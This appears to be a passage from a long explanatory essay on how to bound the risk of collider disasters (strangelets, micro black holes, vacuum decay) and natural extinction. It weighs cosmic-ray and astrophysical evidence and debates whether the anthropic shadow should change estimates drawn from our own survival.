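| Cosmic ray and target | Collisions on the Moon | Limit on a disaster at RHIC |
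|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10^28 | 2 × 10^−11 |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10^23 | 2 × 10^−6 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^−5 |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | 1 (no limit) |

These limits use 1/N, which corresponds to about 63% confidence, so the 95% limits are three times as large. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* gives figures ten times as large as those in the first three rows, also from the Brookhaven group's analysis. The choice of row changes the limit far more than either of these factors. Jaffe and colleagues favour the first row, because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold. Someone who rejects both judgements has to use the last row, where the Moon's survival provides no limit.

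Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a more serious gap, which arises if collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair. At RHIC, these strangelets would drift out slowly and could settle in the surrounding iron or concrete. On the Moon, they would be moving so close to the speed of light that the first nucleus they hit would almost certainly shatter them. Every lunar limit would then fail, including the one in the first row. Jaffe's group considers this kind of production physically unmotivated but agrees that the Moon offers no useful limit if it occurs.

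To close the gap, Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays of nearly equal energy that occasionally collide head-on in space. A strangelet produced in such a collision would be slow. Let p be the chance that a RHIC-like collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Counting only collisions between the heaviest nuclei, they calculated that ten billion years of these collisions would leave about 10^−41 p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10^57 cubic centimetres of gas, so it would collect around 10^16 p strangelets.

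A strangelet that consumed a star would release about 100 times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova. A galaxy with 2.5 × 10^10 stars would have about 2.5 × 10^16 p of these explosions a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argue that half that many extra explosions would have been obvious. This requires p to be below 10^−19, which limits the chance of a disaster over RHIC's ten years to 2 × 10^−8. They get the same limit for stars that convert too slowly to explode, because such stars would outshine the rest of their galaxy.

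This argument also has a gap, because it requires a strangelet made in space to last for the millions of years it takes a star to form, while one made at RHIC needs only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in matter. If strangelets' lifetime fell between these two, the ones in space would decay harmlessly and we could infer nothing from the supernova rate. The lunar limits avoid this objection but fail if the products are slow. Neither argument would rule out a strangelet that forms only at rest and decays within, say, a second.

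Jaffe and colleagues concede that this leaves no fully satisfactory limit based on observation alone. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that the concession was new. In its first report, the group had claimed very large safety factors based on the Moon and other astrophysical evidence, and it changed its position considerably in the revised version. Kent adds that the possible flaws do not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

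We therefore have to rely more on that case. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while a collision of heavy nuclei is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Jaffe's group used a deliberately generous model of how particles clump together and estimated one negative strangelet of a representative size per 10^46 collisions.

The theory mattered even more for the LHC, whose heavy-ion beams have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's. Cosmic rays become rarer at higher energies, and Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 50,000. Over ten years at a similar collision rate, the limit on the risk would be only about one in a thousand. Ellis and colleagues relied instead on measurements RHIC had since made. The particles from its collisions matched what a heat bath at about 1.6 trillion degrees would produce,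 far above the temperature at which a strangelet would fall apart. Collisions of copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same model as collisions of gold. That fit supported using iron in the lunar argument and implied that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

### Black holes and dense stars

Black holes raise the same problem of speed. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked which bodies could stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray. An electrically charged black hole loses energy steadily as it passes through matter. Earth would stop one with a mass below about 7,000 GeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If such objects were stable and dangerous, both bodies would have collected many long ago.

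A neutral black hole interacts only through gravity. One made in a natural collision would hit something about once on its way through Earth and continue into space, and even the Sun could not stop it. The survival of Earth and the Sun is therefore not evidence against neutral black holes. The LHC, however, might produce a few that are slow enough for Earth to hold.

Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stellar cores that pack about the mass of the Sun into a body the size of Earth. A path through the centre of a white dwarf crosses nearly two million times as much matter as a path through Earth. That is enough matter to stop neutral black holes in every case where one could consume Earth before the Sun dies.

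The rest of the argument is a series of checks on whether white dwarfs really have run the experiment:

- Strong magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays, so only white dwarfs with weak fields count.
- An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so it makes fewer black holes than a single proton of the same energy. Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, in which all the cosmic rays are iron, and still found that a suitable star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.
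- The trapped black holes would have to grow quickly enough to matter. Even with the slowest growth they considered plausible, they would destroy the star within about 80 million years.

Astronomers know of white dwarfs that meet these conditions and are much older than that. Giddings and Mangano list eight, four of them at least a billion years old. They also found that, in the slowest stage, a black hole grows about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in Earth. A black hole that took 100 million years to consume a white dwarf would take about two trillion years to consume Earth.

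How fast a black hole grows depends on how many dimensions there are, counting time as one. With six, it could consume Earth in tens of thousands of years. With seven, it would need at least six billion years, and with eight or more, about 100 billion, long after the Sun has died. White dwarfs cannot stop the heaviest black holes if there are eight or more dimensions, so Giddings and Mangano used neutron stars, which are denser still.

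Neutron stars have very strong magnetic fields that weaken incoming cosmic rays. But many neutron stars orbit an ordinary star, and cosmic rays that hit this companion could make neutral black holes, which would reach the neutron star unaffected by its field. The limit from neutron stars is weaker if the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. This matters little for Earth's safety, because the limit is needed only in cases where black holes would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to destroy Earth.

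Any of this would be needed only if several unlikely things were true together: gravity became strong at LHC energies, black holes failed to evaporate, and they still lost their electric charge through a quantum process closely related to evaporation. Nobody has a consistent theory in which all three happen.

### Detectors whose loss we would have survived

Each of these arguments treats the survival of some object as evidence that the collisions are safe. That survival is ordinary evidence only if we would still be here to notice had the object been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore recommend looking at objects whose destruction would not yet have affected life on Earth.

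The other planets are the nearest candidates, and none of them has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. If one had, we would detect its gravity pulling on its neighbours but see no planet there. The 3/N rule also works for lengths of time. Seven planets over 4.6 billion years make about 32 billion planet-years without a collapse, and setting e^(−32/τ) equal to 0.05 gives a timescale τ of at least 11 billion years. This treats the planets as equally exposed and independent. Earth's own age, taken at face value, gives a lower bound of only 1.5 billion years.

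Tegmark and Bostrom point out that the planets are no use as detectors if their destruction would also have destroyed us, either through a common cause or because a collapsing planet threw out strangelets or black holes that then reached Earth. They partly address this problem by looking further away. Some planets around other stars block part of their star's light when they pass in front of it, which shows that these planets have not collapsed. Stars would capture stray particles more easily than planets would, yet many stars are more than ten billion years old. If a chain reaction were spreading from star to star more slowly than light, we would see growing dark spheres in the sky.

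The energy released by the Moon's collapse could also destroy life on Earth. Dar and colleagues expect conversion to strange matter to release several million electronvolts for each proton or neutron. At five million, the Moon would release about 3.5 × 10^37 joules. Earth would receive about 2 × 10^33 joules of this, roughly ten times the energy needed to pull the planet apart against its own gravity. Even if 99% of the energy left as neutrinos, which pass through matter almost without effect, the rest could boil the oceans thousands of times over. The Moon's survival is therefore subject to nearly the same selection effect as Earth's. Supernova counts in other galaxies avoid this problem.

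| Surviving object | Accident it could reveal | Would we have survived its loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Charged black holes | No |
| The Moon | Strangelets | Probably not |
| Other planets of the Sun | Strangelets, black holes | Only if the collapse released little energy |
| Planets of other stars, distant old stars | Strangelets, black holes | Yes, unless the destruction spreads |
| White dwarfs and neutron stars | Black holes | Yes, unless the destruction spreads |
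| Our region of space | Vacuum decay | No |

Even one old white dwarf of the right kind is strong evidence that natural collisions don't produce dangerous black holes, despite a different bias in the data. A catalogue of stars contains only those that still exist, so if black holes had destroyed half of the white dwarfs, the other half would still look healthy. But on Giddings and Mangano's figures, a star that should have trapped 5,000 dangerous black holes has a chance of about e^(−5000) of having trapped none.

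### Vacuum decay has no outside detector

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied the cosmic-ray argument to vacuum decay in 1983. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that collisions in Earth's atmosphere were not enough. These reach about a million GeV, which later accelerators might exceed. Collisions between two cosmic rays in open space can reach 10^11 GeV. A decay that began anywhere in our past light cone would have reached us by now, and Hut and Rees estimated that about 10^5 collisions of at least 10^11 GeV had taken place in that region. By the 3/N rule, each such collision has at most a 3 × 10^−5 chance of starting a decay.

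At RHIC's lower energy, the count is far higher. Updating later work by Hut on heavy nuclei, Jaffe's group found about 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei. With that count, the 3/N rule limits the chance of vacuum decay at RHIC to 6 × 10^−36. Counting only collisions between gold nuclei raises this limit to about 6 × 10^−26, because gold-like nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron and each collision needs two of them. *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes* (2018) refines the method with measurements from the Pierre Auger Observatory, a large cosmic-ray detector. The paper adds up collisions across the whole range of energies instead of treating all the particles as alike, though it still assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space.

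Taken at face value, these are the strongest limits in any of the safety assessments. They are far smaller than the chance that an argument contains a mistake, a problem that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines. They also depend entirely on our own survival. Ellis and colleagues argue that if cosmic rays could make vacuum bubbles, these would have consumed large parts of the visible universe billions of years ago. But as Tegmark and Bostrom point out, we would see the destruction only at the instant of our own, so every star we can see would look intact however common vacuum decay was. If our survival is not evidence, 10^47 harmless collisions do not limit the risk at all.

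## Decide whether our survival counts as evidence

The dispute over whether our survival is evidence also affects estimates of how often asteroids and volcanoes threaten life. The dispute is easier to follow in those cases because observers can survive some impacts and eruptions and count them afterwards.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that Earth's record makes deadly events look rarer than they are. In its model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that observers survive it. Its example is a volcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. The period is a million years, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

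Imagine 100 planets going through one such period. Fifty have no eruption and keep their observers. The other fifty have an eruption, and observers survive on only five of them. That leaves 55 planets with observers, and five of these, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, a fraction 1 − P of planets has no eruption and a fraction PQ has one but keeps its observers, so the frequency that survivors see is

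PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

The true probability is 1/2, which is 5.5 times the 1/11 that survivors would estimate from their own history. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter and conclude that people who rely on their own history will underestimate the danger by that factor. The ratio equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, so it grows as the event becomes deadlier. With P still at 0.5, it is 1.5 if half of the planets survive an eruption and about 50 if one in a hundred does. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they place no trust in estimates drawn from the past when an event is certain to wipe us out.

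They illustrate the point with impact craters. Nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the past 545 million years, because the impact would have prevented our existence. A curve fitted to the craters we do find would therefore underestimate the rate of the largest impacts. This bias is in addition to erosion, which removes old craters whether or not the impact was dangerous.

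According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow matters only for events that could have killed our ancestors, that are otherwise poorly understood, and whose estimated rate comes mainly from Earth's own record. Astronomers can reduce the bias for asteroids by counting them in orbit, for supernovae by watching stars explode in other galaxies, and for collisions with a passing black hole from what they know of nearby stars. The Moon has preserved its craters better than Earth has, but researchers cannot date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent era about four billion years ago. Supervolcanoes have no comparable outside record. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the Toba eruption may have left only about 1,000 people alive and call it perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened.

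Vacuum decay is their main example of an event with Q = 0. They criticize both Hut and Rees's original cosmic-ray argument and the LHC safety report for treating our survival as reassuring.

### Nets, centenarians and a woman on Mars

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this whole line of reasoning. He argues that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that whether we could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

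He first challenges the comparison with Bostrom's fishing net. A catch of big fish is no evidence about small ones only because we assume that the size of the holes is unrelated to what lives in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, its wide holes would be strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. The net couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone isn't enough to determine what we should conclude.

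Survivorship bias works similarly. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will find that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This says little about the diet, because she could have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If she had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet is healthy. Nobody picked Earth in either way, so Thomas looks for a closer comparison.

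He imagines a series of Earthlings, one in each generation. A supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack is the latest Earthling. Jill lives at the same time on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both know Q and how many eruptions Earth has had, and both want to estimate P. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack from existing but would not have affected Jill. If the anthropic shadow were real, Jack would have to correct for it and Jill would not.

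But they have the same evidence about eruptions. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. This could affect Jack's estimate only if he were more likely to be Jack under some values of P than under others. They both already know that exactly one Jack and one Jill exist. Whatever P is, each of them could be either of these two people, and it is natural to treat the two as equally likely. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill.

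One might object that Jack, unlike Jill, knows without looking that no eruption was fatal. Thomas replies that Jack had to learn that he lives on Earth, since for all he knew beforehand, he might have been Jill.

To find what estimate they should share, Thomas compares Jill to a man testing a coin that may be biased. Each time the coin lands heads, his dog has a known chance of barking. The man tosses the coin many times and the dog never barks. If he had not watched the tosses, the silence would be evidence that there were few heads. But he has counted the heads, so the silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. Eruptions correspond to heads and extinction to barking. Jill has counted the eruptions, so she should estimate P from their frequency, and so should Jack.

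### Two effects that cancel

The formula for what survivors see is still correct, but Thomas argues that reversing it is a mistake. If P is known, survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than P implies. It doesn't follow that people who know only the observed frequency should expect P to be higher than that frequency.

Suppose Q is 0.1, as before, and there are two kinds of planet. P is 1/2 on the dangerous kind and 1/11 on the safer kind. There are 100,000 of each at the start, and eleven periods pass.

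| | Dangerous planets (P = 1/2) | Safer planets (P = 1/11) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Still have observers after 11 periods | 139 | 39,100 |
| Still have observers and have had exactly one eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

The 139 surviving dangerous planets have had one eruption each on average, a frequency of 1/11, as the formula predicts. Most survivors on the safer planets have seen no eruption. But suppose someone knows only that her planet has had one eruption in eleven periods. There are 54 dangerous planets with that record and 3,855 safer ones, so the chance that she lives on a dangerous planet is about 1.4%.

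Her survival for eleven periods favours the safer kind of planet by 281 to 1. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption favours the dangerous kind by 3.9 to 1. Together, these two pieces of evidence favour the safer kind by 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same odds, so the combined result doesn't depend on how deadly the eruptions are. If she took her survival for granted and used only the 3.9 to 1, she would think there was an 80% chance that she lived on a dangerous planet.

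Thomas compares this omission to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Jack's survival has already made low values of P more probable before he looks at the geological record. The record then brings his estimate back up, but only to the observed frequency.

A more general formula in the 2010 paper leads to the same answer. Ćirković and colleagues consider N occasions on which a disaster could happen. With P and Q as above, the probability that k disasters happen and observers survive them all is

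C(N, k) × P^k (1 − P)^(N−k) × Q^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k occasions bring disaster. Q appears only in the last factor, and P does not appear there. For a given record, the formula is therefore largest when P equals k/N, the observed frequency, whatever the value of Q. The factor of 5.5 appears only if we divide by the probability of surviving, which removes the evidence that survival provides.

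The same reasoning applies to craters. If no 100-kilometre asteroid has hit Earth in 545 million years, ordinary statistics exclude an average interval between impacts shorter than about 180 million years at 95% confidence. This limit is weak for such a rare event only because the record is short.

### When the event is certainly fatal

When Q = 0, survivors have no past catastrophes to count. The 2010 formula gives them an observed frequency of zero for every P below 1, so the 2010 paper argues that the record is worthless in this case.

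Jack knows that he belongs to the nth generation and that there have been no eruptions. The second fact follows from the first, and Thomas agrees that it adds nothing. But the existence of an nth generation is itself evidence about P, because its probability is (1 − P)^n. After 1,000 generations, that is about 0.37 if P is one in a thousand and 0.00004 if P is one in a hundred. The 3/N rule therefore still applies and limits P to about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

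An observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate, since P can't be less than zero and might be more. The same is true of the observed frequency of heads when a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, and that isn't an anthropic effect.

One can avoid this conclusion only by taking survival to the present as given before comparing values of P. Our history, however long, then cannot lower the estimated risk. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* opposes a similar move in the debate about the origin of life, arguing that a selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world but not why a world with life exists.

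If Thomas is right, the roughly 10^47 harmless collisions between cosmic rays count fully as evidence, and the very low limit they place on the risk of vacuum decay at RHIC holds. He also uses this reasoning to recalculate Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on natural vacuum decay.

However, the comparison with Jill is weaker for vacuum decay, because a bubble that destroyed Earth would destroy Mars too, and no witness could survive to estimate the rate. Thomas therefore has to rely on his general principle that only the evidence we have matters. Someone could accept his argument about volcanoes and still reject it for vacuum decay, but they would have to explain why Jack learns less about the danger from his history when the same event would also have killed a bystander on Mars.

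### Humanity's track record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this fact to bound the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, which makes the chance of lasting t years e^(−μt). They then asked how high μ could be before our survival became far less likely than it would be at a rate of one in 100 million a year.

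| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes survival 10 times less likely | Annual risk that makes survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They tested for the anthropic shadow. A species can't study its own past until it has developed something like language, writing or science, a step they call observerhood. If this step is slow, every species that studies its past will find that it has survived for a long time. They therefore recalculated the likelihoods assuming that humanity had survived long enough to become observers, and tried several models of how long that takes.

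In the simplest model, species become observers by chance at a constant rate. The limits then hardly change, however low that rate is. In the worst case the likelihood becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt), which raises the limit of one in 87,000 to roughly one in 50,000, and the limit of one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. The effect is small because species facing a high extinction rate can become observers only if they do so unusually early. Suppose extinction comes after 1,000 years on average and becoming observers would normally take a million. The few species that succeed will typically have done so within about 1,000 years, so a 200,000-year record would still be surprising.

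The result is very different if observers always take the same amount of time to emerge. If that time is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years of our record count, and the limit weakens from one in 87,000 to about one in 4,300. If it is the full 200,000 years, the record gives no limit.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible. With an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). Anyone who believes we survived such odds should also allow that humans might have developed science much earlier, since that is hardly less likely than surviving so long. Archaeology supports the idea that the timing could have varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only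 about 45,000 years ago.

Thomas objects that the correction should never have been made, because it treats humanity's becoming observers as background and so throws away evidence. A species with a high extinction rate would probably have died out before reaching that stage. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted t years and has become observers within that time. The probability of this is

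F(t) × e^(−μt),

where F(t) is the chance that a species that has lasted t years has become observers by then. For natural hazards, F(t) does not depend on μ, so it has no effect on the comparison between extinction rates. The original limits therefore return unchanged, even if observerhood takes a fixed 200,000 years.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, criticizes the correction from the other side, arguing that only people who can understand the anthropic shadow should count as observers and that they have existed for about 50 years. Changing the definition makes little difference in the simplest model, where the limits stay within a factor of two even if observers take extremely long to appear. The new definition matters only if such people could not have appeared much earlier than they did.

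Other evidence makes the limits less dependent on this dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the limits with the fossil record of other species, whose fate has little to do with whether we exist. The highest mammal extinction rate they cite is 1.8 per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are easily consistent with the limits derived from our own 200,000 years of survival.

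They also looked for signs that humanity had survived Toba only by luck. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great ape species show no collapse in numbers at that time. If Toba had been as deadly as in the example with Q = 0.1, it should have left clearer marks on other species.

These limits cover only hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they do not apply to nuclear war or a new physics experiment. They can still help assess a natural hazard that modern life has made worse. Suppose someone believes that natural diseases now have a one in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year. They must also believe that modern conditions have raised the natural risk by a factor of at least 14 to 870, depending on which limit they use.

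### Could our survival hide a fragile state?

A planet can have a long and peaceful history and still be close to disaster. Turchin compares Earth to an overinflated balloon, which may last a while if nobody touches it but will burst at the touch of a pin. If we have survived only by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could set it off. Turchin calls this "anthropic fragility".

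It requires four things to be true. We must have escaped a probable catastrophe by chance, and the danger must depend on some quantity that builds up towards a threshold, as pressure does in a balloon. Human actions must push that quantity in a new way, and we must not know where the threshold lies. Asteroid impacts do not meet these conditions, because almost nothing we do could make a large one more likely.

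In Turchin's toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in Earth's core has an even chance of exploding in any 100 million years. Earth has lasted for 45 such periods, which only about one planet in 35 trillion (2^45) would survive. The survivors would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million years. If the explosions were ten times as frequent, only about one planet in 10^135 would survive, but the survivors' expected future would be only ten times shorter. So the natural danger would not be urgent. But if people sent a nuclear-powered probe to the core, the extra fuel might trigger the explosion.

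The main application is to the climate. Earth has been up to 15°C warmer than today without becoming a permanent hothouse, which suggests that the threshold for runaway warming is higher than that. Turchin argues that the anthropic shadow makes this record unreliable and that we should reduce the estimate about tenfold, which could put the threshold as low as 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming. Particle colliders are another example, because if our vacuum were already close to decaying, an experiment unlike anything in nature might trigger the decay.

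Thomas's argument undermines the tenfold reduction. If our survival is evidence, a hypothesis that gives it odds of one in 35 trillion loses almost all its probability to any hypothesis that makes survival likely, unless the first was vastly more probable to begin with.

That is possible in principle, and Turchin gives an example. Suppose 10,000 dangerous planets each have a 1% chance of survival, and ten safe planets are certain to survive. About 100 dangerous planets and all ten safe ones will end up with observers, so most observers will owe their existence to luck. Survival still counts as evidence here, because it reduces the odds in favour of a dangerous planet from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. The disagreement is about how common each kind of planet was at the start. Turchin cites a 2020 computer simulation by Tyrrell in which chance played a large part in whether Earth-like planets stayed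 habitable. But he concedes that SIA is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

The pin and the balloon remain a useful warning even without an anthropic shadow. Suppose a balloon will burst at some pressure from 1 to 10 units, with each whole number equally likely, and it is still intact at 5. It must then burst somewhere from 6 to 10, so adding one more unit has a one in five chance of bursting it. Someone living on the balloon would get the same answer as someone watching from across the room, since both know that it has held at 5. Neither can infer from how long it has held at 5 whether it will hold at 6.

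For the same reason, an experiment without a natural counterpart may be dangerous whether or not our survival is evidence.

### The premises behind the disagreement

Anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from a long history about the rate of certainly fatal events has to take our survival to the present as given, however high that rate is. This has odd consequences in everyday cases. Suppose a patient has taken a new drug daily for 1,000 days without knowing how likely each dose is to kill her. Her doctor, reading her chart, would conclude that a dose is very unlikely to be fatal. But if she took her own survival as given, she would have to stay as worried as she was on the first day.

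A defender of the shadow could reply that the patient was alive before her first dose, whereas a catastrophe in Earth's distant past would have prevented us from ever existing. They would still have to explain why this difference matters. One possible reason is that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history, since every such observer has a long past. This is a choice of reference class, and Brewer and colleagues note that many attempts to formalize anthropic reasoning run into the problem of how to choose one.

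Thomas's argument also depends on the premise that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to the known chances, which some philosophers dispute. For example, if a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, someone with no special information should be 30% confident of heads. This premise leads to problems when the result affects how many people exist, even though it seems obvious.

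A fair coin decides whether Ana's world contains 10 people or 100. She can consider the two sizes equally likely either before or after she learns that she is number 7, but not both.

Thomas thinks she should match her estimates to the chances after she learns who she is. We normally reason about chances when we already know who we are, and he sees no reason for those judgements to depend on what we would think in the bizarre situation of not knowing. Someone who insists on matching the chances before learning who they are will reach different estimates of catastrophic risk, because a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live. But this would change Jill's estimate as well as Jack's, even though no eruption on Earth could have prevented her existence.

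## Calculate a limit from the date when Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit that would hold even for someone who takes our survival for granted. They based it on Earth's formation date, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If destructive events are frequent, the few civilizations that ever exist should nearly all arise early, before such an event destroys their region of space. We live on a planet that formed late, which is evidence that these events are rare.

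### From formation dates to a limit

The calculation starts with a curve f(t), the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took this curve from the Milky Way model in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* (Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson, 2004). The model multiplies the star formation rate by the chance that a star has enough heavy elements to form a rocky planet, but not so many that a giant planet forms and destroys it. It then multiplies the result by the chance that life there escapes nearby supernovae.

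Suppose that catastrophes sterilize a typical region at a constant rate 1/τ, beginning at the Big Bang. A planet that forms at time t and needs a further time s to produce observers will succeed only if its region stays intact for the whole of t + s. The chance of that is

e^(−(t+s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ).

Nobody knows how long observers take to evolve, but the limit doesn't depend on it. As long as this time, s, has the same distribution on planets that formed early and late, the factor e^(−s/τ) reduces the number of observers by the same proportion for every formation date. The formation dates that observers find therefore follow the curve f(t)e^(−t/τ).

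The next step is to renormalize this curve (rescale it so that the probabilities add up to 1). This removes information about how few regions survive and leaves only the comparison between early and late planets, so the limit does not count our survival as evidence.

If equal numbers of planets formed at 5 and at 9.1 billion years and τ is 2.5 billion years, the later group produces e^(−4.1/2.5), or about 0.19, times as many observers as the earlier one. If τ is 1.1 billion years, it produces 0.024 times as many. For each τ, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated what fraction of all observers live on planets that formed at 9.1 billion years or later. That fraction is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. These three values of τ are their lower limits at 95%, 99% and 99.9% confidence.

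A much simpler formation history happens to give the same three numbers. Suppose habitable planets began to form 1.6 billion years after the Big Bang and continue to form at a steady rate forever. The fraction of observers whose planet formed at least as late as ours is then e^(−7.5/τ), because Earth formed 9.1 − 1.6 = 7.5 billion years after the first habitable planets. Setting this fraction equal to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 gives τ = 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1 billion years. The limit depends mainly on how much later Earth formed than the first habitable planets.

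The figure of 1.1 billion years is a lower limit on τ. The true value could be a trillion years, or natural catastrophes of this kind might never happen. The limit is easy to misread as an estimate. *Are you confident about that?* (Ball 2005), a news column published the day before the paper, reported the conclusion as one habitable planet sterilized every 1.1 billion years, with 99.9% probability.

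Ball also suggested that Tegmark and Bostrom might be deriving knowledge from ignorance by assigning equal probabilities to events we know nothing about. They assign no probabilities to τ, but they do treat us as a random draw from all the observers who ever live, which is a form of SSA.

### How early did other planets form?

Tegmark and Bostrom thought that the assumptions behind the formation curve could change their results by about 20%. Astronomers have since revised some of those assumptions, and most of the revisions imply that more planets formed early. That strengthens the limit, because it makes Earth's late formation more surprising if τ is short.

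In their 2004 model, Lineweaver and colleagues found that 75% of the stars now suited to complex life are older than the Sun, but they assumed that complex life takes about four billion years to evolve. Without that assumption, only 30% of the stars suited to any life are older. Tegmark and Bostrom's method requires the curve without this assumption, because the factor e^(−s/τ) already allows for the time that evolution takes.

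The model also treats rocky planets as more likely around stars with more heavy elements, which were scarce early on. Exoplanet surveys do not support this. In *Shaping Galactic Habitability*, Spitoni, Palla and colleagues (2025) cite several in which Earth-sized planets are about equally common around stars with a wide range of compositions. They assume that every star with more than about a tenth of the Sun's proportion of iron has the same chance of forming a rocky planet, before allowing for the effect of giant planets.

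*The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) shows how such a change can affect the curve. It finds that 77% of suitable stars are older than the Sun, almost the same as the 2004 figure. But these stars are on average 3.1 billion years older, compared with about one billion in the earlier model. The factor e^(−t/τ) gives the most weight to the earliest planets, so two histories with the same share of older stars can lead to quite different limits.

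Supernovae may also be less of a threat than the 2004 model assumes. In that model, planets exposed to four times Earth's supernova danger have almost no chance of complex life. This rules out many old planets in the inner Galaxy, where the danger was once 20 times Earth's. Barnes, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood*, estimate that a supernova must explode within about one light-year of a planet to kill everything on it. They expect a massive star to explode that close about once in 100 trillion years in a galaxy like ours, and once in 25 billion years even in the crowded centre of a galaxy that is forming stars very quickly. More distant explosions could cause mass extinctions, but life on Earth regained its diversity within about ten million years after the mass extinction about 445 million years ago, which a burst of gamma rays may have caused.

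Studies of the whole universe also find many planets older than Earth. *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* (Lapi, Boco and colleagues, 2024) finds that the formation of Earth-like planets peaked roughly 4.3 billion years after the Big Bang, almost five billion years before Earth formed. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (2015) estimates that 80% of existing Earth-like planets formed before the Solar System. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) cites the small planets of Kepler-444, which formed when the universe was about 2.8 billion years old, and says there is no reason to think that these were the first. A model in *From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (2026) estimates that about 1.7 × 10^19 temperate rocky planets formed in the first 1.4 billion years after the Big Bang, in a volume equal to that of the observable universe.

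To see how much this matters, we can repeat the calculation with a standard formula for the rate of star formation in the whole universe, which *Solar Hegemony* (2025) uses to study a related question:

rate ∝ (1+z)^2.7 / (1 + ((1+z)/2.9)^5.6).

Here z is the redshift, which measures how much the universe has expanded since light from a given era was emitted. The second row of the table comes from converting z to time and integrating numerically, on the assumption that every star is equally likely to have a habitable planet. The third row is based on the harsh assumption that no habitable planet formed in the first 2.8 billion years.

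| Formation history | τ above, at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Bostrom's, from the 2004 model | 2.5 billion years | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| All stars in the universe | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| The same, but no planets before 2.8 billion years | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

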